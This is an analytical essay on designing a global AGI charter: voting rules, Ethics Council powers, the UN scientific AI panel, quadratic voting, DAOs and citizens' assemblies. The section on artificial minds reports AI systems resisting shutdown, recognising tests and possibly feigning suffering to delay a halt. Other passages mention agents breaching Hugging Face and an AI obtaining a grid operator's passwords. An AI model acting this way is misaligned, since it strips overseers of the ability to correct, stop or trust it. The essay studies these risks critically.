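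The IAEA is the best evidence that major powers will join a body that can outvote them. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined in 1957, at the height of the Cold War, although neither had a veto on the Board. In June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and either could have vetoed it under the Security Council's rule.

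One weakness of this comparison is that the nuclear powers accepted majority voting in a body that could do little to them. The five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspection, and serious violations by other countries go to the Security Council, where all five have a veto. An AI council with authority over training would have power over the leading countries' most valuable projects, so those countries would have much more reason to demand protection.

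Great powers could get much of the protection they want without a formal veto. At a quota of 61, A can block any measure if one small member votes with it, because the remaining members have only 60 votes. A great power with one dependable ally would therefore give up very little, though it might have to pay for the ally's loyalty with aid or cheap chips. The council could now act when a great power was completely alone in objecting, which is probably when its objection deserves the least weight.

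A power might also accept limits in return for something it needs. Forethought lists reasons for the United States to share control of a joint project, including help with the cost, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. Forethought admits that many of their demands seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. China is harder to persuade with such offers, since the United States already restricts its access to advanced chips, but easing those restrictions could be part of a bargain.

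If the two powers still insisted on a veto, the charter could limit it to new duties, such as a lower training threshold. Neither power could then block routine inspections or incident reports under rules that the members had already accepted.

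## Deciding what the Ethics Council can do

A charter could also restrain the Governance Council by giving a second body some power over its decisions. In the 2024 framework, the Ethics Council only advises, so the Governance Council wins every disagreement, and no rule determines who appoints the Ethics Council. Drafters have to settle the Ethics Council's powers and appointments together, because members chosen by the Governance Council would probably seldom criticize it.

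### Four levels of power

Under the weakest design, the Ethics Council gives its advice in private. Its members can speak frankly, and companies have less reason to hide trade secrets from them. But the Governance Council can suppress an inconvenient opinion, and after an accident nobody outside could tell whether it had been warned.

A stronger design would require the Ethics Council to publish its advice and the Governance Council to answer in writing before its decision takes effect. The Governance Council would still make the final decision, but governments and journalists could later compare its stated reasons with what happened. The charter would need a deadline for the advice, or the Ethics Council could hold up a decision by saying nothing. The charter would also have to let both councils withhold details that could help an attacker.

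A power to delay would let the Ethics Council suspend an approval for, say, 60 days. The British House of Lords can similarly hold up most bills for about a year, after which the House of Commons can pass them without its agreement. A delay helps if something can change in the meantime, for example if a new test produces results. It can also settle the matter, since a company racing a rival might drop a disputed feature rather than wait.

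The strongest design requires the Ethics Council's consent, so that a system needs approval from both councils.

| Design | The Governance Council wants to approve a system, the Ethics Council objects | The Ethics Council wants to stop a system, the Governance Council does not |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Governance Council wins, perhaps without anyone knowing of the objection | Governance Council wins |
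| Published advice and a duty to answer | Governance Council wins after giving reasons | Governance Council wins after giving reasons |
| Power to delay | Ethics Council wins for 60 days, then the Governance Council | Governance Council wins |
| Power to refuse consent | Ethics Council wins | Governance Council wins until the approval expires |

The last entry depends on how long approvals remain valid. If they were permanent, the Ethics Council would lose all influence over a system after approving it. If each approval expired after a year, the Council could refuse to renew it.

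### What a second opinion is worth

Whether a consent rule makes people safer depends on how often the two councils make the same mistake. Suppose they review 100 unsafe systems, and the Governance Council wrongly approves 20 while the Ethics Council wrongly approves 30. If their errors are independent, the Ethics Council also approves 30 per cent of the Governance Council's 20, so requiring both approvals cuts the number of unsafe systems that get through from 20 to six. But if the same evidence misleads both councils and their errors overlap as much as possible, the Ethics Council also approves all 20, and they still get through.

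A second council also blocks more safe systems. If the Governance Council wrongly refuses 10 per cent of them, the Ethics Council wrongly refuses 20 per cent, and their errors are independent, then 72 per cent of safe systems (0.9 × 0.8) pass both. Wrongful refusals therefore rise from 10 per cent to 28 per cent.

| | Governance Council alone | Both, with independent errors | Both, with errors that overlap as far as possible |
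|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems approved | 20% | 6% | 20% |
| Safe systems refused | 10% | 28% | 20% |

An Ethics Council that shared all the Governance Council's blind spots would double the number of wrongful refusals without stopping a single unsafe system.

Real councils would fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that in 10 of the 100 unsafe cases, both councils wrongly approve the system because the company's test report hides the danger. Among the other 90, the Governance Council wrongly approves 10 and the Ethics Council 20. If those errors are independent, both councils would approve about two of the same systems. In total, about 12 unsafe systems would be approved by both, twice as many as if all the councils' errors were independent.

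The Ethics Council therefore needs its own evidence, from testers with direct access to the system or at least from a different laboratory than the one the Governance Council uses. It also needs its own staff, because an analyst who briefed both councils could mislead both. Different people should choose each council's members. The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues offers a model, since governments nominate eight of its members and indigenous organisations nominate the other eight. Limiting members to a single term would remove one reason to please the people who appoint them.

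Lucas Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, proposes an easier way to produce disagreement. His design for a "Gardener Federation" of humans and AI systems includes a bureau that must offer at least one adversarial interpretation of every major decision. This would guarantee that somebody looked for mistakes. But people may stop listening to a bureau that objects every time, and so miss a real warning.

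Even if the two councils are independent, they should not have to agree on everything. Suppose they receive 1,000 applications, of which 50 are unsafe. With the error rates above, requiring both councils to approve each application stops seven more unsafe systems than the Governance Council would alone, but also refuses 171 more safe ones. That is worthwhile only if approving an unsafe system does more than about 24 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. If half the applications are unsafe, the rule stops 70 more unsafe systems and refuses 90 more safe ones, so the threshold falls to about 1.3 times. A drafter could therefore require joint consent for the most dangerous training runs and releases, and let the Ethics Council delay the others.

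Orders to stop a system need a different rule. If the councils misjudge an unsafe system that is already running as often as they misjudge a new one, the Governance Council acting alone would fail to stop it 20 per cent of the time. If a stop order needed both councils and their errors were independent, both would vote for it only 56 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.7), and the system would keep running the other 44 per cent. Assis's design has this weakness because using emergency powers requires a two-thirds vote in each of two bodies. He wants to prevent abuse, but the rule would also block some justified emergency action.

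### Three earlier ethics bodies

UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST) shows what published advice can achieve. UNESCO set it up in 1998, and the director-general appoints its 18 members, who serve in a personal capacity. In 2019 a COMEST working group published a study of AI ethics that called for a global instrument. More than two years later, in November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the subject. COMEST also has no say over particular products. An Ethics Council that worked the same way could improve a charter's general rules, but would be of little use when a company wanted to release a system within a month.

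Google announced the eight members of its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved the council nine days later, before it had held any of the four meetings planned for that year. One member had withdrawn, and more than 2,000 employees had signed a petition to remove another, the president of a conservative American think tank, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google had chosen every member and could abolish the council with an announcement. An Ethics Council would be safer if the charter guaranteed its existence. It would also need an appointment process that people accepted before they saw the names, because a council with diverse moral views will always include someone whom many people find objectionable.

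Meta's Oversight Board has real power over a narrow subject. It reviews the company's decisions about particular posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has promised to carry out its rulings unless that would break the law. The Board's wider policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond to them within 60 days. In May 2021 the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that it could not be indefinite. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

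The Board had less influence over the rules. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its policy on hateful speech, and the Board later criticised it for acting hastily. An Ethics Council that could refuse consent to individual systems would also have less influence over the standards if the Governance Council could rewrite them alone. Meta's funding arrangement is worth copying in part, because paying for the Board through a trust makes it harder for the company to cut off the money during a dispute. The trust will eventually need more money, however.

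### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which set the terms of the Global Dialogue, also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

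More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, who also served on Glenn's expert panel, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel's job is to assess existing research in an annual report and in shorter briefs on urgent subjects. Its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and they cannot cover military AI. The panel has no power to set rules or inspect anyone. Of the four designs, published advice is the closest to the panel's role, but no government has a duty to answer the panel.

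The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents on 21 September. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's findings. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to. Bengio said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel judged that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents.

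The brief appeared about ten weeks after the breach. That was fast for a new body with 40 members on several continents, but it suggests that a 60-day delay might be too short for an Ethics Council that started its research only after an application arrived. The Council's staff would have to follow large projects from the beginning.

Governments disagreed over how closely they should be involved in the UN's AI panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted a channel for government guidance and a bigger role in nominations, while richer countries fiercely opposed any such influence. He points out that experts achieve little if governments ignore them but lose credibility if governments steer them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change lets governments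 approve its summaries line by line, which gives them a stake in the findings but slows the work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested a compromise for AI, in which an advisory council could review the experts' report and add footnotes.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, find the panel's safeguards inadequate. The panel has named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but has not disclosed how much they gave or on what conditions. It has not published its members' declarations of interest either. Tucker and colleagues want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion, and pooled funding so that no donor is tied to a particular report, though they do not allege that anyone has captured the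 panel. Oweke adds that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. This is the shared-evidence problem from the worked example. An Ethics Council that took no industry money could still repeat the industry's mistakes if it had no tests of its own.

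The panel is also not fully independent of the UN's own offices. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reports that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. All three also supply staff to the panel's secretariat, though the UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. The United States, which opposes global governance of AI in general, also objected to "the nontransparent way" of choosing members. An Ethics Council that could refuse consent would meet stronger objections than this panel, which can only write reports.

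Oweke says in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that governments can review the panel's mandate in 2027 or 2028 and might expand its role to include work on norms. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, thinks the panel is redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already cover the subject.

### Scientific findings and ethical judgements

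Setting norms would take the panel beyond science. If testers find that a system ignored an order to shut down in three of 1,000 trials, other testers can repeat the test and correct the result. Whether that rate is acceptable for a system that runs hospital equipment is an ethical judgement, and people who accept the same figure can disagree about it. The judgement depends on how many patients the system would help, who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it.

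The General Assembly partly separated the two tasks by asking the panel to assess evidence and putting the ethical implications of AI on the agenda of the Global Dialogue. The 2024 framework gives both tasks to its Ethics Council, so a member chosen for her knowledge of indigenous law might have to vote on whether a security test was reliable.

A complete separation is impossible, because scientists make value judgements when they choose what to study and how to describe it. Tucker and colleagues ask why the preliminary report gives so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and so little to the harms of existing systems, and note that this matches the research interests of some prominent members. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the report's treatment of responsibility, but approves of a line that traces harm mainly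 to decisions about design and deployment.

When to act is also an ethical question. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may not get it until it is too late. Scientists can estimate how long the evidence will take, but those estimates don't determine how much danger people should accept while they wait.

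The Ethics Council's opinions should therefore state the findings they rely on separately from the judgement, so that critics can dispute either one. They should also record dissent. The UN panel's report represents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point, so readers can't tell who disagreed or why. A scientific panel could supply findings to both councils, but its mistakes would then reach both. When a decision depends on a single result, the Ethics Council should be able to order a second test from someone else.

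### Whose ethics

Human rights law, which the framework includes among the Ethics Council's criteria, would make a good minimum standard because governments have already accepted much of it. Every UN member has ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties. But of the two countries that matter most for AGI, China has not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States has not ratified the one on economic and social rights. The charter would therefore have to list the rights it relied on.

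Smitsman and colleagues also want the council to draw on indigenous knowledge and many cultures. This would correct a weakness in human rights treaties, which mostly protect people and rarely cover rivers or machines. But the council would have to decide what to do when traditions conflict. Suppose a company seeks approval for a system that imitates dead relatives. Some families would find it comforting, but many Aboriginal communities in Australia avoid the names and images of people who have recently died. Human rights law does not clearly settle the question, so the Ethics Council could leave the decision to each country or community. It could not do the same with a system that helped police torture suspects, because the ban on torture applies everywhere.

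A drafter could let the Ethics Council refuse consent only if it found a serious danger to life or a breach of a listed right. The council would publish its other objections as advice. It could then speak for many traditions without imposing any one of them on the world.

The framework's philosophy makes such neutrality harder. Smitsman and colleagues treat consciousness as fundamental and define information as the primary unit of physical reality. The Integral Theory behind their consciousness protocol includes Spiral Dynamics, which sorts worldviews into stages. In their open questions, they refer to "First Tier" and "Second and Third Tier" perspectives and ask how to measure "world-centric" morality. If the Ethics Council used such a scale, it might treat a traditional Muslim or Catholic objection as the product of an earlier stage of development. The council would then include many traditions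 without treating them as equals.

Smitsman and colleagues could reply that every ethical system rests on some view of reality, such as the secular view that consciousness comes from the brain. They also allow for other theories. This is a fair defence of holding such beliefs, but not of writing them into a charter. In 1947 UNESCO asked thinkers from many traditions about the basis of human rights. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that they could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. An AGI charter could likewise let Council members support a shared rule for their own reasons.

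### Artificial minds and the power to stop them

A judgement about sentience could change what the councils may do to a system. The framework would protect any artificial minds that appeared and also encourage AGI to become sentient. Article 4.1 would guide AGI "toward benevolence, sentience, and embodied self-awareness", and Article 6.4 calls for including new forms of artificial sentient life in decisions about AGI. The research would use feedback from the AI systems. The framework leaves open whether investigators must interact with a system to detect sentience or could simply observe it.

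Critics can object that these protections would make a dangerous system harder to stop, and recent evidence strengthens their case. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. A language model trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any, so a dangerous system might delay its shutdown by claiming to suffer.

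Advocates of precaution reply that people have been badly wrong about suffering before. Into the 1980s, surgeons sometimes operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia, partly because many doctors doubted that babies felt pain as adults do. A similar mistake about AI could be far larger, since a company can run thousands of copies of one system. On this view, even a modest chance of sentience justifies some protection.

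The reply is a good reason to investigate claims of sentience, but the investigation can come after the shutdown. A mistaken pause can usually be reversed, whereas waiting could allow a blackout that kills hospital patients. Keeping a copy of the halted system is also practical. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. If a running system had built up memories of its own, the copy would need to include those as well as the files that store the model's training.

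Assis suggests letting registered AI systems object to an order by submitting proof that it conflicts with their recorded commitments. This would trigger a review but give the systems no vote or veto. He admits that large language models cannot honestly produce formal proofs of this kind, so somebody else would have to make the case for today's systems. The Ethics Council could appoint an advocate, provided that the system stayed off during the review.

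Precaution could also apply much earlier. In 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because the machines might suffer. A charter that followed him would delete the aim of sentience from Article 4.1. Smitsman and colleagues would lose one of their main hopes for AGI, but the councils would face fewer cases where protecting people might harm a new mind.

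For the cases that remained, the Governance Council could halt a system alone, but nobody could erase the last copy unless both councils agreed.

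## Linking the councils to decentralised participation

Even with both councils, a few dozen people would make decisions that affect more than eight billion. The 2024 framework would connect everyone else to the councils through online voting and feedback, but it doesn't specify which decisions the public should make. A drafter has to settle which ones before choosing a voting technology, because a method that works well for setting priorities could be useless for stopping a dangerous system.

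The public could set priorities, such as whether safety comes before wider access when the two conflict. It could elect or remove council members, or approve general rules, such as a ban on AI systems that imitate dead relatives. It could also decide individual cases, such as whether to shut down the electricity trading system that obtained a grid operator's passwords.

Individual cases are the least suitable for a public vote. If voters had a week to consider the grid case, the blackout might happen before they decided, and publishing the evidence would show attackers where the grid was weak. A public vote is best suited to setting priorities, because they depend on values and can usually wait a few months. People can also judge general rules if they have time to study them. Electing a world council would be harder, since most voters would never have heard of most candidates and might pick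 the famous ones.

*How to Make AI Serve the Public*, by One Project, a group that campaigns for economic democracy, divides the work in a similar way. Ordinary people chosen by lot would set goals and limits, experts would work out how to meet them, and referendums would ratify decisions that people had already discussed in depth. There is a case for putting only the limits to a global vote. Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to keep deciding what goals their AI systems pursue, and a worldwide majority voting on goals could take that choice away from them.

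### From a verified identity to a vote

Suppose a nurse in Nairobi wants the councils to restrict AI systems that diagnose patients without a doctor. Under the framework, she would first need a verified identity. Article 9.11 calls for "Know-Your-Customer" checks, like those a bank makes before it opens an account, but they should collect as little intrusive information as possible. She would hold her digital credentials herself and could use them to prove that she was a registered participant without showing her passport each time.

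She would then join a DAO and vote with tokens. Smitsman and colleagues do not specify who issues the tokens, how many each person gets or whether people can sell them. The DAO would resemble an ordinary electorate if every verified person received the same number of tokens and nobody could sell them, but a company with shareholders if anyone could buy them.

To stop any person or faction from dominating, Article 9.2 suggests reputation scores, a cap on voting tokens, and quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on a question requires more credits than the last. It doesn't explain how to combine these measures, and they can work against each other. For example, a reputation bonus for experienced participants could restore some of the influence that quadratic voting takes from them.

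The nurse's reputation score would depend on her contributions, her "ethical actions" and her alignment with the constitution's principles. Scoring alignment could penalise dissent. If she campaigned to delete the aim of making AGI sentient, her score might fall, and she could lose influence over that amendment. Long-term engagement would also raise her score, to discourage sudden bursts of activity meant to manipulate a vote. This makes sense, but people with free time and a good internet connection would build a reputation faster than a nurse who works nights.

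A smart contract would count the votes. If she suspected fraud, she could use the dispute protocol, whose first steps are automated. "Decentralized stewardship Councils" could also intervene against suspected manipulation, though the framework doesn't specify who would appoint them or how they would relate to the two main councils.

Article 9.1 is meant to establish how people make collective decisions, but the methods it lists, such as proof of stake, are ways for computers to agree on which entries belong in a blockchain. These methods can help prevent anyone from altering the nurse's vote, but they don't determine whether a simple majority should be enough to restrict medical AI.

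If her proposal won, it would have no clear route to the Governance Council. Voters might elect some council members, but no article gives them that right. The closest link is in Article 9.9, which suggests that independent bodies could sift public feedback, filter out bias and pass important concerns "to leadership". The article doesn't define the leadership or require it to reply. Since the Governance Council would supervise the decentralised bodies, the councils might have more control over voters than voters have over them.

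### Why quadratic voting is supposed to work

Under quadratic voting, v votes on one question cost v² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The last of the v votes costs v² − (v − 1)² = 2v − 1 credits, or roughly 2v.

A voter can decide how many votes to buy by comparing the cost of one more with its value to her. If u is what she would gain from her side winning, measured in credits, and p is the chance that one more vote changes the result, the extra vote is worth pu. Once she has v votes, another costs about 2v, so she should keep buying until 2v = pu, which gives v = pu/2. Someone with three times as much at stake therefore buys three times as many votes.

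This lets a minority with a lot to lose defeat a majority that cares only a little. Suppose 60 people would each gain 1 unit from a new data centre, and 40 would each lose 3 units because it would take their water. With one vote each, the data centre wins 60 to 40. If people buy votes in proportion to their stakes, it loses 120 to 60, matching the ratio of total losses to total gains.

The argument assumes that voters all see the same chance that an extra vote will matter, understand how the decision would affect them, and act independently. It also assumes that a credit is worth the same to everyone. If people bought credits with money, a billionaire would hardly notice the price of 10,000 credits and would buy more votes than a farmer who cared just as much.

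A charter could instead give everyone the same number of credits to spread over many questions, and ban people from selling their credits. This would remove the advantage of wealth, but votes would then show only how much a person cared about one question compared with the others. Someone who might lose her job, water and electricity to AGI would have no more credits than someone with a mild interest in all three subjects.

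### One person with a hundred accounts

Quadratic voting also fails if one person can pose as many. With 10,000 credits, a person can buy 100 votes on a question. By splitting them among false identities, she can get many more:

| Identities | Credits for each | Votes for each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

Splitting the credits equally among n identities multiplies her votes by √n. If the system also gave each new identity free credits, she would gain even more.

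Plain token voting does not have this weakness, because 10,000 tokens give 10,000 votes however many accounts hold them. But it gives the most power to whoever owns the most tokens. Caps and quadratic voting can limit that power only if identity checks stop people from dividing their tokens among several accounts.

Strict identity checks would exclude many of the people Smitsman and colleagues most want to include. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity and more than two billion are still offline. Face or iris scans could register people without papers, but people can't replace their faces or irises if the data leaks. In 2023, concerns about privacy and security led Kenya to suspend Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman that gave people digital tokens after scanning their irises.

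Even perfect checks would not prevent collusion. A company could pay 100 real people to spend 100 credits each and get the same 1,000 votes. Public voting makes this bribery easier, because the company can see whether people voted as promised. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 large DAOs and found that only one, Illuvium, hid votes during the voting period, and it revealed them afterwards. In an AGI vote, a permanent public record could also expose the nurse to punishment by her employer or her government. The charter would need a secret ballot, probably with cryptography to prove that the count was right, though few voters could check the proof themselves.

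AI also makes false identities easier to create and maintain. Software can run thousands of accounts that post sensible comments for months, so a long record of constructive participation no longer proves that an account belongs to a person. If the charter also let verified AI systems vote, it would need a rule on whether 10,000 copies of one system counted as one voter or 10,000.

### Turnout and power in existing DAOs

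The 48 DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' sample had the largest treasuries among active, public DAOs on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain. In a second study, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) counted who could vote in these DAOs as of September 2025. Thirty-six required people to register their tokens before voting, and in 32 of these, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. In Uniswap, which runs a currency exchange, about 63 per cent of all tokens were eligible, but holders had registered only 19 per cent. *QOC DAO* (2025) cites turnout as low as 20 to 30 per cent of token holders in important votes, without giving a sample size.

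Low turnout makes it easier for an organised group to win. Suppose a million people joined an AGI DAO and 2 per cent of them voted on a technical question, 12,000 for a new safety rule and 8,000 against. A developer that persuaded 5,000 employees to vote against the rule could defeat it by 13,000 to 12,000 without using any false identities.

Power is also very unequal among those who vote. Pahari and colleagues cite research on Compound, a lending service where as few as three voters controlled a majority of the votes cast on an average proposal. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes an analysis of 872 DAOs. In 7.54 per cent of them, insiders such as developers and administrators had enough votes on average to decide alone. Such control was unusual, but insiders could still have great influence in the other DAOs.

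Letting busy people delegate their votes may not help much. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), a study of 14 DAOs, cites earlier work suggesting that delegation can raise turnout but also concentrate power. In Uniswap, delegates linked to large venture capital firms attracted a disproportionate share of delegated votes.

Ballot design might matter too. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) finds that voting patterns are associated with the choice of the proposal's author and with an option's stance and position on the ballot. Proposal authors may know what is popular and list it first, so the association does not prove that position changes votes. Still, showing each voter the options in random order would take almost no effort. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports approval rates above 90 per cent in most of the DAOs it studied on the Internet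 Computer, another blockchain network. Such rates could come from real agreement, or from a few people controlling both the proposals and the votes.

Where votes are for sale, an attacker can take over the whole organisation. Pahari and colleagues describe how one person acquired enough voting power in a DAO called Synthetify to pass a proposal that sent that person the DAO's treasury. A company facing a costly pause in training would have a similar reason to buy votes in an AGI DAO.

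Many DAOs guard against this by giving a few people special powers. In the 24 of the 48 that hold their votes off the blockchain, trusted people carry out the results and an authority can veto them. Only two of the 48 let anyone put a proposal to a vote. In practice, many of the largest DAOs are more like a council that consults its members than a self-governing public.

These DAOs mostly manage financial software, and investors can usually buy their tokens, so an AGI body that gave everyone equal votes might do better. DXdao, one of the 48, used tokens that holders could not transfer, and its largest voter had only about 5 per cent of the voting power. Voting should also be free. Voters usually pay a fee to record a vote on a blockchain, and more people took part in Uniswap's free opinion polls than in its binding votes.

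### Votes weighted by expertise

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) gives DAOs a more definite job than the 2024 framework does. Its proposal, ETHOS, covers AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with little supervision. ETHOS would list every agent in a global registry and assign it to one of four risk tiers. It would ban agents for mass surveillance, require audits and constant monitoring for those that diagnose patients, and require little more than self-certification for personal assistants.

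Governments, developers, auditors, ethicists, civil society groups and users would vote on the risk thresholds, the ethical guidelines and the approval of high-risk agents. Doctors' votes might count for more in decisions about medical AI, and participants with a good record could gain influence. People who verified data about the agents would have to deposit tokens, which they would lose if they approved false information. Smart contracts could withdraw an agent's certificate or freeze its use.

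Disputes would go to digital courts with jurors recruited online. For example, if an agent distributing disaster relief neglected remote villages because cities were cheaper to reach, the villagers could file a complaint, and independent verifiers would check the agent's records. Chaffer and colleagues also explore making agents legal entities with compulsory insurance, so victims could collect compensation.

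An advantage of ETHOS is that voters would know what they were deciding and what would follow from the result. But the power to set the voting weights could matter more than the votes. If 1,000 members of the public had one vote each and 50 experts had 30 each, the experts would hold 1,500 of the 2,500 votes and could win any vote alone. With 15 votes each, they would hold 750 of 1,750 and would need support from at least 126 members of the public. Someone must also decide who counts as an expert, and AI companies employ many of the people with the strongest claim to be one.

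ETHOS would also have voters approve individual systems, and they would need technical and often confidential evidence to do so. Chaffer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework and suggest pilot programmes in a single industry such as finance.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly deals with low turnout by inviting people at random (sortition), as many courts do with jurors. Members hear from experts with different views, question them, discuss the evidence in small groups and then vote. They don't need reputation scores or tokens, and organisers verify a few hundred identities instead of millions.

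One Project proposes a Global AI Assembly (GAIA) based on this method. Assemblies would decide what AI should be for and which risks are unacceptable, and a technical body modelled on the IAEA would turn their decisions into enforceable standards. Local assemblies would handle local questions, such as whether a town should accept a data centre. GAIA's experts would answer to the assemblies, which reverses the chain of supervision in the 2024 framework.

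Governments would do most of the enforcing, through existing laws and control of the chip supply. One Project argues that GAIA could work without China if the democracies that control this supply cooperated, though GAIA would then have no authority over Chinese training runs.

How well an assembly represents the world depends on its size. Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of the world's population, roughly the population of Germany. The chance that a randomly chosen assembly of 100 people includes none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. For an assembly of 1,000 it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. A group a tenth of that size would still be missing from the larger assembly 37 per cent of the time. Organisers can reserve places only for the small groups they think of.

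Chance can also change the result of a close vote. If 52 per cent of the world's people supported a rule, supporters would be in a minority in a random body of 100 about 31 per cent of the time, and in a body of 1,000 about 10 per cent of the time. Requiring a two-thirds majority would make it very unlikely that an assembly adopted a rule most people opposed just because of who was drawn. Many of those invited also decline. Organisers can correct for age, sex and education, but those who accept will probably still be more interested in politics than those who refuse.

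National citizens' assemblies have a mixed record. Ireland's assembly on abortion, with 99 citizens and a chair, recommended changing the constitution in April 2017. A parliamentary committee then studied the proposals, and 66 per cent of voters approved the change in a referendum in May 2018. In France, the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of the proposals made by the climate convention's 150 members. One Project also cites the French convention, but overstates its power by calling its recommendations binding.

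Global exercises have had less effect. In 2009 a project called World Wide Views brought together about 4,000 people in 38 countries to discuss the same climate questions on the same day. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people, recruited from places chosen by lottery, met online and sent a declaration to the climate summit in Glasgow. DemNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, points out that the declaration contained seven broad, one-sentence statements, one of which called on all governments to enforce the Paris Agreement. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) are more hopeful. They want a lasting institution that would involve millions of people in the debate about AI, and they reported that organisers were already setting one up, with climate as its first subject.

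A narrower question would probably produce a more useful answer. An assembly asked how humanity should govern AGI may well write another seven sentences, but if it were asked whether inspectors should be able to pause a training run on suspicion alone, drafters could put its answer directly into a charter.

A 2023 exercise suggests that the public can give specific guidance on how AI should behave. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model on the online platform Polis. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own, and trained a model on it. This model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's constitution,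 and showed less social bias.

One Project says such exercises have shaped the rules for AI behaviour at Anthropic and OpenAI. The effect at Anthropic was small. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights. The participants had no right to demand more, and none of them represented people in other countries.

### Consultation, agenda-setting and binding votes

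In the Anthropic exercise, the company asked the public for opinions and then decided for itself. A charter could give the public more power by letting it put proposals to the Governance Council, which would have to reply, or by making the public's votes binding.

| Link to the Governance Council | Legitimacy | Speed | Expertise | Exposure to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Low if the council can ignore the answers | Days or weeks | The council can correct public misunderstandings | High if anyone can comment online, but false comments decide nothing by themselves |
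| Agenda-setting with a duty to reply | Medium to high, because the council must explain a refusal | Months, but urgent work can continue | The council can reject an unworkable proposal, but must give reasons | Medium, since a false campaign can waste the council's time |
| Binding votes | Potentially highest, if people accept who voted and how | Months for an informed vote | Voters need good briefings, since nobody can correct their mistake | Highest, because winning the vote settles the matter |

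Open consultations are easy to flood with fake comments. In 2017 the American communications regulator received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A broadband industry campaign had generated millions of them, and a college student had used software to submit more than seven million. Current AI could make each fake comment different, and so harder to detect.

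The European Citizens' Initiative is a precedent for letting citizens set the agenda. If a proposal gathers a million signatures, including a minimum number in each of at least seven EU countries, the European Commission must respond within six months, but it does not have to propose a law. An AGI charter could let a citizens' assembly send the Governance Council up to five proposals a year. The Council could reject a proposal, but it would have to vote on each one within 90 days and publish its reasons and how each member voted.

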